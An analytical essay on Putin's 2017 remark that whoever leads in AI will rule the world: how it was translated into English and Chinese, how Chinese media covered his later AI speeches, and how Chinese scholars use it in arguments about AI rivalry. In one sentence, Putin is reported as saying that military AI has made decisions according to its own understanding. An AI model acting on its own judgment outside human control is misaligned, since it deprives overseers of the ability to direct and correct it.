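# Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, in Chinese media and policy writing

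## What Putin said on 1 September 2017

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told an audience of schoolchildren that whoever becomes the leader in artificial intelligence (AI) will be the ruler of the world. English-language outlets reported the remark the same day, and it is now a stock quotation in writing about AI and international politics. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with it. In July 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* still presented it as "an outlook on geopolitical dominance". Chinese journalists and policy writers also quote it, often as evidence of great-power competition.

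Putin made the remark at a careers event for teenagers. It is usually quoted as a single sentence, but he said a good deal more.

### The open lesson

In Russia the school year begins on 1 September, the Day of Knowledge. Putin often marks it with an open lesson broadcast to classrooms across the country. The Russian news site Meduza called these lessons a tradition in *Vladimir Putin to give open lesson as part of Russia's mandatory patriotism class* (2023). By then they were part of a compulsory series of patriotic classes.

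Putin held the 2017 lesson, on choosing a profession, in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow, where he was also due to meet participants in a careers forum. According to RIA News' *President of Russia: Vladimir Putin will hold an open lesson in Yaroslavl* (2017), talented schoolchildren would get help with their future work from representatives of Roskosmos (the state space corporation), Rosatom (the state nuclear corporation) and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre. Some of the students were signing their first contracts with companies that day.

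The open lesson's official title was "Russia Focused on the Future". Putin's office expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch it online, according to the Kremlin's English account, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Participants first saw videos about large Russian projects: the Northern Sea Route, new nuclear icebreakers, a launch centre for super-heavy rockets, 3D printing and telemedicine.

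The fullest English description of the lesson is *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*, by the Russian state broadcaster RT. RT reported that the lesson lasted 45 minutes, the standard Russian academic hour, and that Putin talked to students around the country by satellite link. Citing the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, RT put the total audience at over a million, including students and teachers from 16,000 schools. Besides AI, Putin talked about space, medicine and the capabilities of the human brain, and he told the students that eye movements can operate various systems.

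Putin made the 2017 remark while addressing a million pupils by video, not in a strategy document or a speech to generals. He would have known that journalists were listening, so the remark still has meaning, but the setting limits how much a reader can infer about policy from one sentence.

### The gap in the official text

The Kremlin's English text does not contain the sentence. Johnson's Russia List, a newsletter of material about Russia, republished a version that covers only the "opening remarks", which do not mention AI. In them, Putin congratulates pupils, teachers and parents, gives the number of new schools, recalls Russia's thousand years of history and urges the students to choose a career early. The promising fields he lists are space exploration, new energy sources, transport, biology, cognitive science, medicine and education.

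He does talk about competition at some length. He tells the students that other countries have larger populations or more effective technology and administration than Russia, so the students must do better than competitors all over the world as well as earlier generations of Russians. He distinguishes competitors from enemies: "I am not talking about enemies of every stripe." He says Russia needs "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty and improve its people's lives. This passage, which is official and complete, supports the claim that Putin saw technology as a contest between countries better than the famous line does.

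Putin must have made the remark later in the lesson, after the part that the Kremlin's text covers. The remark is known from news reports, with no fuller official transcript to accompany them. The lesson went out live by video, so a recording could show his exact words.

There is little doubt about the substance of what Putin said. Several outlets reported the same series of remarks on the day or soon after, in translations different enough that they can't all be copies of one English text. RT revised its report 35 minutes after first publishing it but did not change the quotation. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reports that Putin repeated the claim in November 2026 and recalled making it "10 years ago", though it had been nine.

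### The Russian sentence and its English versions

The usual Russian wording is "Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере, будет властелином мира". The final phrase, властелин мира (*vlastelin mira*), is the best supported part, because Infox.ru used the same phrase, with the noun in the plural, to report what Putin said in 2026. The rest is no more certain than a press quotation, and only a recording could confirm every word.

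Three English versions of the passage appeared in early reports. One is from RT, and another is from the Associated Press, in *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017). The third ran in Gant News, a local American outlet, without a news agency credit.

| Remark | RT | Associated Press | Gant News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise and danger | "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict" | "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now" | "huge opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to foresee today" |
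| The leader | "Whoever becomes the leader … will become the ruler of the world" | "the one who becomes the leader … will be the ruler of the world" | Same words as RT |
| Monopoly | He would not like anyone to "monopolize" the field | "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" | Better that no single "pair of hands" gains a monopoly |
| Sharing | Russia would share its know-how with the "entire world", as it shares nuclear technology | Russia would be ready to share its know-how with other nations | Russia would share its technology, as it does "atomic and nuclear technology" |

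The three versions look like separate translations of the surrounding remarks, but Gant News and RT give the famous sentence in identical words. One may have borrowed it from the other, or both may have taken it from a common source.

The two versions differ slightly in wording but not in meaning. RT repeats the verb, saying that whoever *becomes* the leader will *become* the ruler, while Associated Press has "becomes" and then "will be". If the usual Russian wording is right, Associated Press is more literal, because the Russian also changes verb, from станет ("becomes") to будет ("will be"), and opens with тот, кто ("the one who"). This difference is useful for tracing which version a later writer used, and the Chinese rendering also repeats its verb.

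The word translated as "ruler" is властелин, which is grander and more old-fashioned than правитель, the ordinary Russian word for someone who governs a country. It is closer to "lord" or "master", and Russian readers know it from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*, *Властелин колец*. "Ruler of the world" partly loses the storybook tone of "lord of the world". Putin was talking to children, and some of the grandeur may be hyperbole for their benefit, though this is a guess. Either translation conveys his claim that leadership in AI brings dominance.

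In both English versions, the leader could be a state, a company or a person. Some journalists made it a country almost at once. Gant News wrote of "the country that takes the lead", and Fox Business' *Russia's Putin: Artificial intelligence leader will rule world* wrote of the country that masters the technology, adding that it would also be the leader "in military might". Associated Press's opening line instead made the winner whoever "reaches a breakthrough" in developing AI. Unlike leading a field, a breakthrough suggests a single finishing line, which makes the contest sound much more like a race.

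The paraphrases then spread along with the quotation. Wang Xueying's report for the English service of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule the world*, opened with the "breakthrough" version. It also gave two translations of the line about opportunities and threats, a sentence apart, as though Putin had made the point twice.

### The remarks around it

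Putin began by calling AI the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", in RT's translation. He then spoke of its opportunities and threats, said that the leader in AI would rule the world, said he did not want anyone to monopolise the field, and promised that Russia would share the technology if it became the leader. Fox Business, drawing on Associated Press, also reported his forecast that drones will fight future wars and that the side whose drones lose will have no choice but to surrender. RT and Gant News do not include this forecast, so he may have made it at a different point in the lesson.

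In that order, the remarks form a short argument: whoever leads in AI will hold enormous power, it would be bad for anyone to hold that power alone, and so Russia would share the technology. The famous sentence is the premise, and the conclusion is about avoiding a monopoly. When the sentence is quoted alone, readers have to guess why a president would say it to schoolchildren. The obvious guesses are that he was boasting about what Russia would do or calling on the country to race for the lead in AI.

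Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, reported the remark in *Russia Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to World Domination* (2017). The article moved Putin's mention of AI's opportunities and threats after his line about ruling the world, and left out both his comment on monopoly and his offer, sincere or not, to share the technology. Its first sentence said his comments had helped to fuel a "digital arms race" between the United States and Russia. Frank Cilluffo, a security specialist at George Washington University, told VOA that Putin was "sending a message" and that the United States must not lose the race.

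Other accounts also shortened the remark, but more playfully. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opened with Russian students receiving "tips on planetary domination" from their president, a funny line that summarizes his remarks poorly.

Three days after the lesson, Meyer (2017) complained in the Fortune article *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. "That's not quite what he said", Meyer wrote, and quoted Putin's lines on monopoly and sharing. He related Putin's warning to the worry of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk that the first developer of a very powerful AI might leave every rival behind.

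Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* made the same complaint, though it misdated the lesson to 2 September. It said the "more assuring" remarks were "lost in the din" and, drawing on a report by Harvard's Belfer Center, explained that Putin's recent record of shaking the West had left people unwilling to be reassured. Gregory C. Allen, a co-author of the report, thought the fear reasonable. He wrote that Russia was behind in AI, but that it had never led in internet technology either and had still built a force of hackers able to knock out part of Ukraine's power grid.

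Allen's point is a fair caution against reading the full passage too kindly. Putin gave up nothing by promising to share, because Russia was not the leader in AI and had no obvious prospect of becoming one. His comparison with nuclear technology is also less generous than it sounds, because Russia's civil nuclear "sharing" is largely an export business, in which Rosatom builds and fuels reactors for paying customers who then depend on it for decades. A country that expects to come second or third also has good reason to oppose monopolies. Putin did not name a possible monopolist in 2017, but he later made this interest explicit. At an AI conference in Moscow, the Associated Press reported, he called the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and objected to systems that reflect Western ethics and public policy.

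Bernard Marr, a business author, suggested an even milder reading on the LSE Business Review blog. Putin might have meant the benefits of AI to business and society, with the "rulers" being new business and social leaders rather than dominant nations. Putin's sentence allows this reading because it names no country, but the remarks around it make the reading hard to sustain. The "we" who would share the technology is Russia, and the model for sharing is nuclear technology, which states control. Marr himself concluded that, "worryingly", Putin most likely meant both the benefits and national dominance.

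Putin's reported words are best read as a competitor's warning, rather than a plan for world domination or a plea for openness. On this reading, he thought AI would bring great power to whoever led in it, wanted Russia among the leaders, and did not want another country to monopolize it.

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, weeks before Putin spoke, so his remark cannot have prompted it. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

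## The Chinese wording and its repetition in the news

One Chinese rendering of the 2017 remark is 谁成为这一领域的领导者，谁就将成为世界的统治者. In pinyin romanisation, it is *Shéi chéngwéi zhè yī lǐngyù de lǐngdǎozhě, shéi jiù jiāng chéngwéi shìjiè de tǒngzhìzhě*. A close translation is "Whoever becomes the leader in this field will become the ruler of the world".

| Chinese | Pinyin | Literal gloss |
|---|---|---|
| 谁 | shéi | who |
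| 成为 | chéngwéi | become |
| 这一领域的 | zhè yī lǐngyù de | this field's |
| 领导者 | lǐngdǎozhě | leader |
| 谁就将 | shéi jiù jiāng | who then will |
| 成为 | chéngwéi | become |
| 世界的 | shìjiè de | the world's |
| 统治者 | tǒngzhìzhě | ruler |

The meaning is the same as in the Russian and English versions, but the Chinese sounds more like a proverb.

### The pattern and the key words

The proverbial tone comes mostly from the pattern 谁…谁就…. Chinese uses the question word 谁 ("who") twice for the same unnamed person, where English uses one "whoever". The pattern has no word for "if", and 就 ("then") links the two halves. A common example from language teaching is 谁先来，谁先吃 ("whoever comes first eats first"), which also omits 就.

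The two halves of Putin's sentence also match closely in Chinese. Each has 成为, then a noun with the possessive particle 的, then a word ending in 者. This suffix turns "lead" into "leader" and "rule" into "ruler". Chinese translators commonly use the same pattern for the British geographer Halford Mackinder's 1919 dictum that whoever rules Eastern Europe commands the Heartland, and so on up to the whole world. A Chinese reader who knows Mackinder's line could easily hear Putin's as another law of geopolitics.

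这一领域 means "this field". Putin had just been talking about AI, so the schoolchildren knew which field he meant, but a Chinese writer who quotes the sentence alone has to mention AI first or change the phrase to 人工智能领域, "the field of artificial intelligence". English writers face the same problem. Stefan Leijnen (2021), in *Here's what you need to know about the new AI 'arms race'*, quoted Putin as saying "Whoever becomes the leader in AI". The substitution doesn't change the meaning, but a search for the exact Chinese sentence will miss every version that uses 人工智能领域 instead.

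The choice of 统治者 for "ruler" matters more. It is the plain word for someone who holds political power over a country or people, and Chinese Marxists use the same root in 统治阶级, "ruling class". That makes it closer to the ordinary Russian правитель than to the grander властелин that Putin reportedly used. Two alternatives would have given the sentence a different flavour:

- 主宰者 (*zhǔzǎizhě*) is a master, someone who decides the fate of others. Chinese writers also use it of gods and destiny, so it is probably the nearest match to властелин.
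- 霸主 (*bàzhǔ*) is a hegemon. The word goes back to the strongest lords of the Spring and Autumn period (eighth to fifth centuries BC), who dominated the other states while the Zhou king kept his title. It shares a character with 霸权, "hegemony", which Chinese officials routinely use when they criticise American power.

With 霸主 (hegemon), the winner would almost certainly be a state, and the sentence would sound slightly reproachful. 统治者 (ruler) leaves open who the winner is, as the Russian does. But it is in one respect the stronger claim, because a ruler governs other states rather than only dominating them.

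### From English or from Russian?

The Chinese wording repeats the verb 成为 ("become"). RT's English version also repeats its verb, but the usual Russian wording does not. RT's version was easy to find. IBTimes UK's *'The cause of World War 3'*, about Elon Musk's reaction to the remark, quoted it and credited RT. A Chinese journalist could well have translated RT's version.

This is weak evidence, though, because a translator working from Russian would probably also write 成为. 谁就是 ("is") is possible, but 将成为 is natural for something that has not happened yet, and the 谁…谁就… pattern lends itself to repetition anyway. China's state news agency, Xinhua, has reporters in Moscow, and the Russian state agency Sputnik publishes in Chinese, so the remark could reach Chinese media without passing through English.

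The remarks quoted around the sentence would give better clues to its source. A Chinese report that has Putin talking about a "breakthrough" (突破) probably drew on the Associated Press, whose report opened with that word. One that compares sharing AI with sharing nuclear technology more likely drew on RT or a Russian text. If a writer quotes only the famous sentence, the source is hard to identify.

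### The missing reports of September 2017

Web searches for the exact Chinese sentence have found no Chinese-language report from September 2017, so it is unclear which Chinese outlet carried the remark first, what source it named, and whether it included Putin's comments on monopoly and sharing.

Such a report probably exists, since the State Council had published its AI plan only weeks earlier and CGTN covered the remark in English. Old pages may have gone offline, or Chinese reporters may have translated the sentence differently.

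Hong Kong's South China Morning Post also covered the remark within days, running an English-language story from the American business channel CNBC, Ryan Browne's *Elon Musk says global race for AI*. The story was about Musk's warning, prompted by Putin's remark, that such a race could start a third world war. Browne wrote that, according to Putin, the "first global leader in AI" would become the ruler of the world. Putin's reported sentence has no "first", and adding it has much the same effect as Associated Press's "breakthrough".

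### Later uses

Later examples from Hong Kong and the mainland web are also in English. Asia Times, a Hong Kong-based site, republished an article by Olajide Olugbade from Pacific Forum, an American policy institute. Olugbade shortened the ending to "will rule the world" but kept the context better than most, saying that the line came from a talk about the dangers of one country monopolising AI. Leijnen's article is on the World Economic Forum's Chinese site and has a Chinese section label, but it should not count as a Chinese rendering because the quotation is in English.

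No Taiwanese example has turned up either, but a search in mainland Chinese would probably miss one. Taiwanese media use traditional characters, write Putin's name as 普丁 instead of 普京, and call AI 人工智慧 instead of 人工智能.

Sputnik's Chinese service published at least three reports on Putin and AI in the autumn of 2026. None of those three includes the remark, even though the service's job is to present Russian views to Chinese readers.

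The earliest of them, *普京：世界尚需学会与人工智能共存* (2026) ("Putin: the world has yet to learn to coexist with AI"), covered Putin's speech on 1 October at the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly meeting of Russian and foreign experts. He asked what AI's rapid development would do to human intelligence and humanity's spiritual and cultural heritage. He also warned about the military use of AI and said there were already recorded cases of it making decisions according to its own understanding.

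Seven weeks later Putin was in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Sputnik's *普京：俄罗斯在人工智能领域具有全球优势* (2026) ("Putin: Russia has global advantages in AI") reported his closing press conference. He said Russia had companies active in many countries and plenty of energy, including nuclear power, hydrocarbons and hydropower, and he called it a good partner for countries that want to develop AI. This was largely a pitch for Russia as an energy supplier, since whoever leads in AI will need a great deal of electricity.

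### The speech of 26 November 2026

A week after Shenzhen, Putin had a better occasion to return to the 2017 remark when he spoke at AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has hosted in Moscow every year since 2019. He spoke on 26 November 2026, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also attended. Sputnik and Xinhua both reported the speech, and Xinhua cited the Kremlin's website, so neither the speech nor its main proposals are in doubt.

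What he said about ruling the world is much less clear. The claim that he repeated the line comes from Infox.ru, which paraphrased the line and directly quoted only his reminder that he had said it before. The Russian business outlet RBC reported almost the opposite the same day. According to its article *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), Putin had revised his words about the "ruler of the world" and now held that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work together.

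Both accounts could describe the same passage, in which Putin recalled his old claim and then qualified it. RBC's version has more support. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All Areas* (2026), a long English round-up of the speech, also reported him saying that possessing the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. But neither Sputnik nor Xinhua reported the line about ruling the world, and no Kremlin text containing it has turned up. The safest conclusion is that Putin referred to the 2017 remark, though it is uncertain whether he still stands by it.

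RBC also altered the remark, reporting that Putin used to say a *monopoly* in AI would make its holder ruler of the world. This merges his separate points about the leader and about monopoly. One version of RBC's headline also described the monopolist as a country.

#### What Chinese readers got

The main Chinese account was by Xinhua's Moscow correspondent, Luan Hai. His report, *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (2026) ("Putin: Russia needs to update its national AI strategy to 2036"), began with Putin saying that Russia must update the strategy to gain a leading position in AI research and development. This goal loosely matches the first half of his famous sentence, but the report does not include the claim that the leader will rule the world.

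Luan then set out Putin's four demands for supporting Russian models:

1. Digitise large amounts of reliable data and use it to train them.
2. Put an options page in every operating system on mobile devices in Russia, so that users can choose an AI model or agent, including a Russian one.
3. Create conditions that speed up the adoption of Russian models, to encourage investment in them.
4. Use AI more widely in research and in national projects on frontier technology, so that discoveries turn into products sooner.

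The report also covered data centres, which Putin wanted the state and private investors to build together, and limits on what AI agents may do without human control. It ended with a description of seven humanoid robots and six actors dancing for the two presidents.

Other Chinese-language outlets chose different parts of the speech. Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026) ("Putin proposes updating the national AI strategy to 2036") covered little beyond the proposal and some background on the conference. *普京：俄罗斯不能再陷入“别人按下按钮就能让一切系统停止运行”的处境* (2026), from Huanqiu, the website of the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, took its headline from Putin's warning that Russia must never again be in a position where others can press a button and stop every system. *普京谈AI：必须避免陷入一种局面* (2026) ("Putin on AI: one situation must be avoided"), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television, also reported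 the button warning, along with his worry that models trained on alien values could pass them on to millions of users unnoticed.

Two of these outlets treated a remark about dependence as the day's memorable line. A country that expects to lead in AI would have less reason to worry about someone else controlling the button.

The evidence does not suggest that Chinese editors left out the ruler line because they found it awkward. Sputnik's English round-up, which was much fuller than any of the Chinese reports, left it out too, though it covered the rising cost of advanced models, the risk to banks that lend to AI projects and the use of AI as a weapon. Reporters covering a policy speech usually lead with the policy.

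### Counting repetitions

The news portal ifeng.com, the official portal China.com.cn, the financial outlet Yicai and the Nanjing newspaper Yangtse Evening Post also carried Luan's text under the same headline. Together with the reports above, that makes eight Chinese-language pages about the speech, none of which includes Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

| Page | Posted (Beijing time) | Credit given | Text |
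|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | 26 Nov, 23:43 | Own report | Separate |
| ifeng.com | 27 Nov, 10:17 | Xinhua | Luan's |
| Xinhua | 27 Nov, 10:18 | Own report | Luan's |
| Yicai | 27 Nov, 10:28 | CCTV News | Luan's |
| Yangtse Evening Post | 27 Nov, 10:28 | CCTV News app | Luan's |
| China.com.cn | 27 Nov, 10:31 | Xinhua's website | Luan's |
| Phoenix Television | 27 Nov, 10:31 | Own report | Separate |
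| Huanqiu, on China.com.cn | 27 Nov, 12:03 | Huanqiu | Partly shared with Luan's |

Five of the eight pages carry the same article by Luan. If Luan had quoted the line about ruling the world, a search would have found it five times within a quarter of an hour, although only one reporter had chosen to quote it. A count of repetitions therefore has to separate original reports from reprints, and the only dependable way to do that is to compare the texts. Credits and posting times can both mislead. Two of the copies credit the state broadcaster CCTV and omit Luan's name, so they look like the work of a second newsroom, and ifeng.com's reprint is timestamped a minute earlier than the version on Xinhua's own site.

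Some reports are still hard to count. Huanqiu's reporter, Zhang Jiangping, cited the Russian agency TASS and the Kremlin's website, and the quotations about the button are not in Luan's report. But Zhang's sentence on regulating AI matches Luan's except for the verb meaning "said", and much of the sentence on people and autonomous systems is also the same. Counting Huanqiu's report as an original brings the total to four, which is slightly generous. A smaller problem is that Sputnik publishes its Chinese articles in both simplified and traditional characters, so a search in both scripts could count each article twice.

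A count of the 2017 remark also has to distinguish exact quotations from looser ones. The full sentence with 这一领域 ("this field"), the version with 人工智能领域 ("the field of AI") and a paraphrase such as 谁掌握人工智能，谁就能统治世界 ("whoever masters AI can rule the world") all repeat Putin's claim, but only the first is evidence that this particular rendering has spread. It would help to count news reports from the time separately from commentary that uses the line years later to show that great powers are competing.

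Search engines are poor tools for tracing the Chinese wording or measuring how often the news repeats it. One web search for the exact Chinese sentence returned Meyer's Fortune article first, and news searches in Chinese returned TechRadar's "quote of the day" first. Both are in English. Search engines match meaning across languages and favour pages they rate highly, so a result may not contain the words in the query. The totals they display are rough estimates, and reprints inflate them.

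An empty search result is also unreliable, because much Chinese news and commentary circulates inside apps such as WeChat, which outside search engines cover badly, and because older pages disappear. These searches did not find the exact sentence in Chinese news, but that is not enough evidence to call it either rare or common there.

An archive covering a fixed set of newspapers would give a better answer. A researcher could search it for each variant of the sentence, year by year, compare texts to remove reprints, and divide the number of articles left by the total number of articles about AI. Without that last step, a rising count might only reflect the growth in writing about AI since 2017.

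## Its use in Chinese policy and academic writing

Searches of Chinese journals and think-tank papers found only one scholarly article that quotes Putin's 2017 remark. There may well be more, since outside search engines cover Chinese journal databases poorly. Several other Chinese scholars describe the same rivalry over AI without mentioning the remark.

### Huang Zhong's quotation and its source

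Huang Zhong, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, quotes the remark in his 2020 article *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent weapons: a new driver of international power struggles"). He gives Putin's words as 谁在人工智能中掌握先机，谁就能主宰世界, or roughly "whoever seizes the initiative in AI can dominate the world".

Huang's version shares the 谁…谁就… pattern with the rendering discussed earlier, but little else. Its opening is further from the Russian, because 先机 means an early advantage, which makes Putin's "leader" closer to a first mover. Its ending is closer to the Russian, because 主宰 ("dominate") is the root of 主宰者, probably the nearest Chinese word to Putin's властелин.

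Huang uses the quotation to support his claim that an arms race in intelligent weapons has already begun. He says Putin "particularly emphasised" that AI matters to the future of all humankind, then quotes the line about ruling the world. He doesn't mention that Putin was speaking to schoolchildren, or that he objected to a monopoly on AI and promised to share the technology.

Huang quotes the remark after a long list of evidence about the United States: the US Army's 25-year robotics strategy, the national security and defence strategies of 2017 and 2018, the 2019 military budget, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of February 2019. In the same passage, his evidence about Russia consists of the remark, a 2008 military modernisation programme that gave intelligent weapons an important place, and a plan to make 30% of military equipment robotic by 2025. Earlier in the article, he also describes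 an AI system in the Su-35 fighter, Russian strike drones and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. His argument would be only slightly weaker without the remark.

Huang's footnote cites an English-language CNN story by Radina Gigova, "Who Vladimir Putin Thinks Will Rule the World", which he dates to 2 September 2017. The sentence therefore went from Russian into English and then into Chinese. Huang probably translated it himself, since he had already used 先机 in a 2019 article for the advantage that AI gives in war. All three of the early English reports compared above included Putin's comments on monopoly and sharing. CNN's probably did too, in which case Huang chose to leave them out.

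He had also seen the remark in two American works about military competition, both of which open with it. He took the 30% figure from one, WIRED's article on the AI arms race, and he cites the other, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In this case at least, the remark reached Chinese scholarship largely through American writing that already treated it as a sign of an arms race.

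The closest match to the better-known Chinese wording is in Chen Zishuai and Jiang Hua's 2023 Global Times feature, *AI将世界推入"全域竞争时代"？* ("Is AI pushing the world into an 'era of all-domain competition'?"). It opens with 谁成为(人工智能领域的)领导者，谁就将成为世界的统治者. The brackets suggest that the reporters replaced "this field" in their source text with the name of the field. They mention that Putin was talking to schoolchildren, then go straight on to Elon Musk's warning about a third world war and to experts on the balance of power. The opening gives no source for the quotation and does not mention monopoly or sharing.

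No Chinese military commentary quoting the remark has been found. Sun Bolin (2026), a member of an expert committee of the Chinese Association of Automation, wrote a survey of military AI called *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI technology as a tool for strengthening the military"). Its abstract quotes Xi Jinping on AI and manufacturing and says that his instructions apply equally to the armed forces. Chinese authors who want to show that AI is important can cite Xi, an obvious domestic authority, which may partly explain why they so rarely quote Putin.

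### Arguments that do without it

In *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("AI and international relations in the next ten years", 2019), Huang forecast a new arms race, greater Western willingness to attack smaller countries, and a higher risk of terrorism and nuclear proliferation. He never mentioned Putin's line, but he wrote a 谁…谁就… sentence of his own about China and the United States: whichever country makes better use of AI through its economic system, and removes the dangers, will recover first from the next economic crisis and have the last laugh.

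In *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响* ("New developments, motives and security effects of Russia's military use of AI"), Wu Qiong (2025), of Ningxia University, cites two later statements by Putin instead of his 2017 remark. In December 2020, Putin said that weapons with elements of AI would largely determine the outcome of battles. In July 2023, he compared AI's importance with that of the Soviet nuclear and missile programmes of the 1940s and 1950s.

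These are better evidence of how Putin sees AI as a state project than his remark about ruling the world. The first is about specific kinds of weapon, such as robotic systems and automated command. The second compares AI with programmes that the Soviet Union spent enormous sums on.

Writers on China and the United States mostly argue from money, hardware and law. Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor at Fudan University, gives the most detailed account in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"？* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"). The trap is the theory that a rising power frightens the dominant one into war. Cai cites:

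- a US Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%
- private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China
- American export controls on advanced Nvidia chips, and limits on China's access to Dutch chip-making machines.

Export controls are especially strong evidence because a government that gives up sales to slow a rival has shown that it cares about the lead. Spending figures need more care. Cai reports that US government AI contracts rose from about $355 million in 2022 to $4.6 billion by August 2023. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in the Tsinghua University report *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of military AI and how China and the US might respond together"), puts the Pentagon's AI investment at about $600 million in 2016 and $927 million in 2020.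 Cai's figures cover contracts and Zhu's cover investment, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), of Tongji University, also start from American policy. The abstract of *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage in the China–US AI contest under Trump 2.0") describes an "America First" approach built on sanctions and light regulation. They still think the two countries could work together on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons.

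### From the remark to a rivalry

Authors who use the remark as evidence of great-power competition rarely spell out the reasoning. It has four steps:

1. Putin said that the leader in AI will rule the world.
2. The remark shows how he sees AI.
3. Other governments see AI the same way.
4. They therefore compete for the lead.

The first step is well supported, but the second is weaker, because a president talking to children about careers has reason to exaggerate, and because Putin then said that nobody should have a monopoly. The remark shows that he thought AI would bring great power, but not that he had a plan to win that power. Wu's later quotations make the second step much stronger.

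Putin could sincerely believe that AI will decide who dominates, but his remark is poor evidence that Russia is a serious contender, because the country is weak in AI. Wu points to Western technology restrictions, backward chip manufacturing and the loss of skilled people, and says that Russian military drones were clearly behind the world's best. Russia aims to reach one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) across all its supercomputers that use AI by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022, the year the American supercomputer Frontier passed one exaflop by itself. According to Federal Reserve figures, Russia and all other countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together have about 7% of high-end AI computing power. *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, published in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, likewise doubted that Russia's abilities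 would match its aspirations.

The third step is the largest leap, since Putin can speak only for Russia. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* takes this step in one sentence, saying that his remarks "reflect a belief, growing in sectors and regions across the world" that AI will be critical. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from other governments. Cai supplies some by quoting the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, which urged the government to prepare to win the AI competition. For China, the best evidence is the State Council's plan of July 2017, which predates the remark.

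The fourth step doesn't follow automatically either. Governments that all expect AI to bring great power might compete, or they might agree on limits because they fear losing. They could also compete for economic growth or better defences without believing that the winner will rule the others. Huang reports that at a United Nations meeting in April 2018, 26 countries, including China, supported an international ban on intelligent weapons, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel refused. Russia's refusal is better evidence of military competition than Putin's remark to the schoolchildren.

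Chinese writers disagree about whether Putin was right that the leader in AI would dominate the world. In 2019 Huang thought that AI could not yet change the basic military balance, because nuclear weapons would still decide it. A country with better AI might aim its missiles more precisely, but precision matters little for a weapon that destroys a city, and the victim might still retaliate. A year later he was less sure, and argued that satellites, drones and AI could help a country find and destroy its rival's hidden nuclear weapons, and might tempt it to threaten nuclear war.

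Huang's earlier view also assumed that AI would remain narrow for the next ten years, outperforming people only at particular tasks. General-purpose models have since made that assumption hard to defend, so his 2019 conclusion is now weaker support for the sceptical side.

Cai gives a different reason for doubt. No country can make advanced AI alone, because American chip design, Dutch machines, Japanese materials and factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on one another. She expects "symbiotic competition", in which China and the United States remain rivals but can't separate completely. Her point about supply chains seems right for now, though export controls are an attempt to exploit this dependence.

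### When perceptions are enough

A defender of the quotation could reply that governments will race even if Putin was wrong, as long as they believe that the leader in AI will dominate or fear that their rivals believe it. This argument follows the logic of the security dilemma.

Wu explains it with two countries. Country A builds weapons to defend itself. Country B can't be sure that the weapons are defensive, so it arms too. A responds, and the two end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Wu takes the idea from the political scientist John Herz, who wrote about it in 1951.

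AI makes the security dilemma worse because a rival's strength becomes harder to judge. Missiles can be counted, but much of the software and hardware behind military AI also has civilian uses, as Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("AI's challenges to international security and their governance"). They describe a view that China and the United States are already caught in such a dilemma, in which Americans see Chinese progress in AI as a threat and the Chinese think they must speed up to withstand American pressure. Zhu and colleagues warn that an arms race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and that a country might take the lead and end up less safe.

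The reply successfully defends part of the argument by explaining why a false belief about AI could still produce a real race. But the quotation is still inadequate evidence, because a researcher has to show that governments hold the belief and act on it, and one sentence from Putin shows this for at most one government.

It can also be hard to show who is reacting to whom. Wu presents Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, as part of Russia's response to NATO's work on unmanned vessels, and dates a 13-country NATO agreement on them to October 2018. But Huang notes that Putin had announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone in March 2018. Russia therefore cannot have begun the project in response to that agreement, though it may have sped it up afterwards, as Wu says.

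Zhu and colleagues also report the more reassuring view that armed forces are cautious and bureaucratic, which slows the race. In one American example, submitting an application to use an AI system took two weeks, getting it approved took six months of data-sharing, and it took another six to twelve months before other departments would let the system run on their platforms. Even if fear leads governments to announce AI programmes quickly, the systems still have to work and officers still have to trust them.

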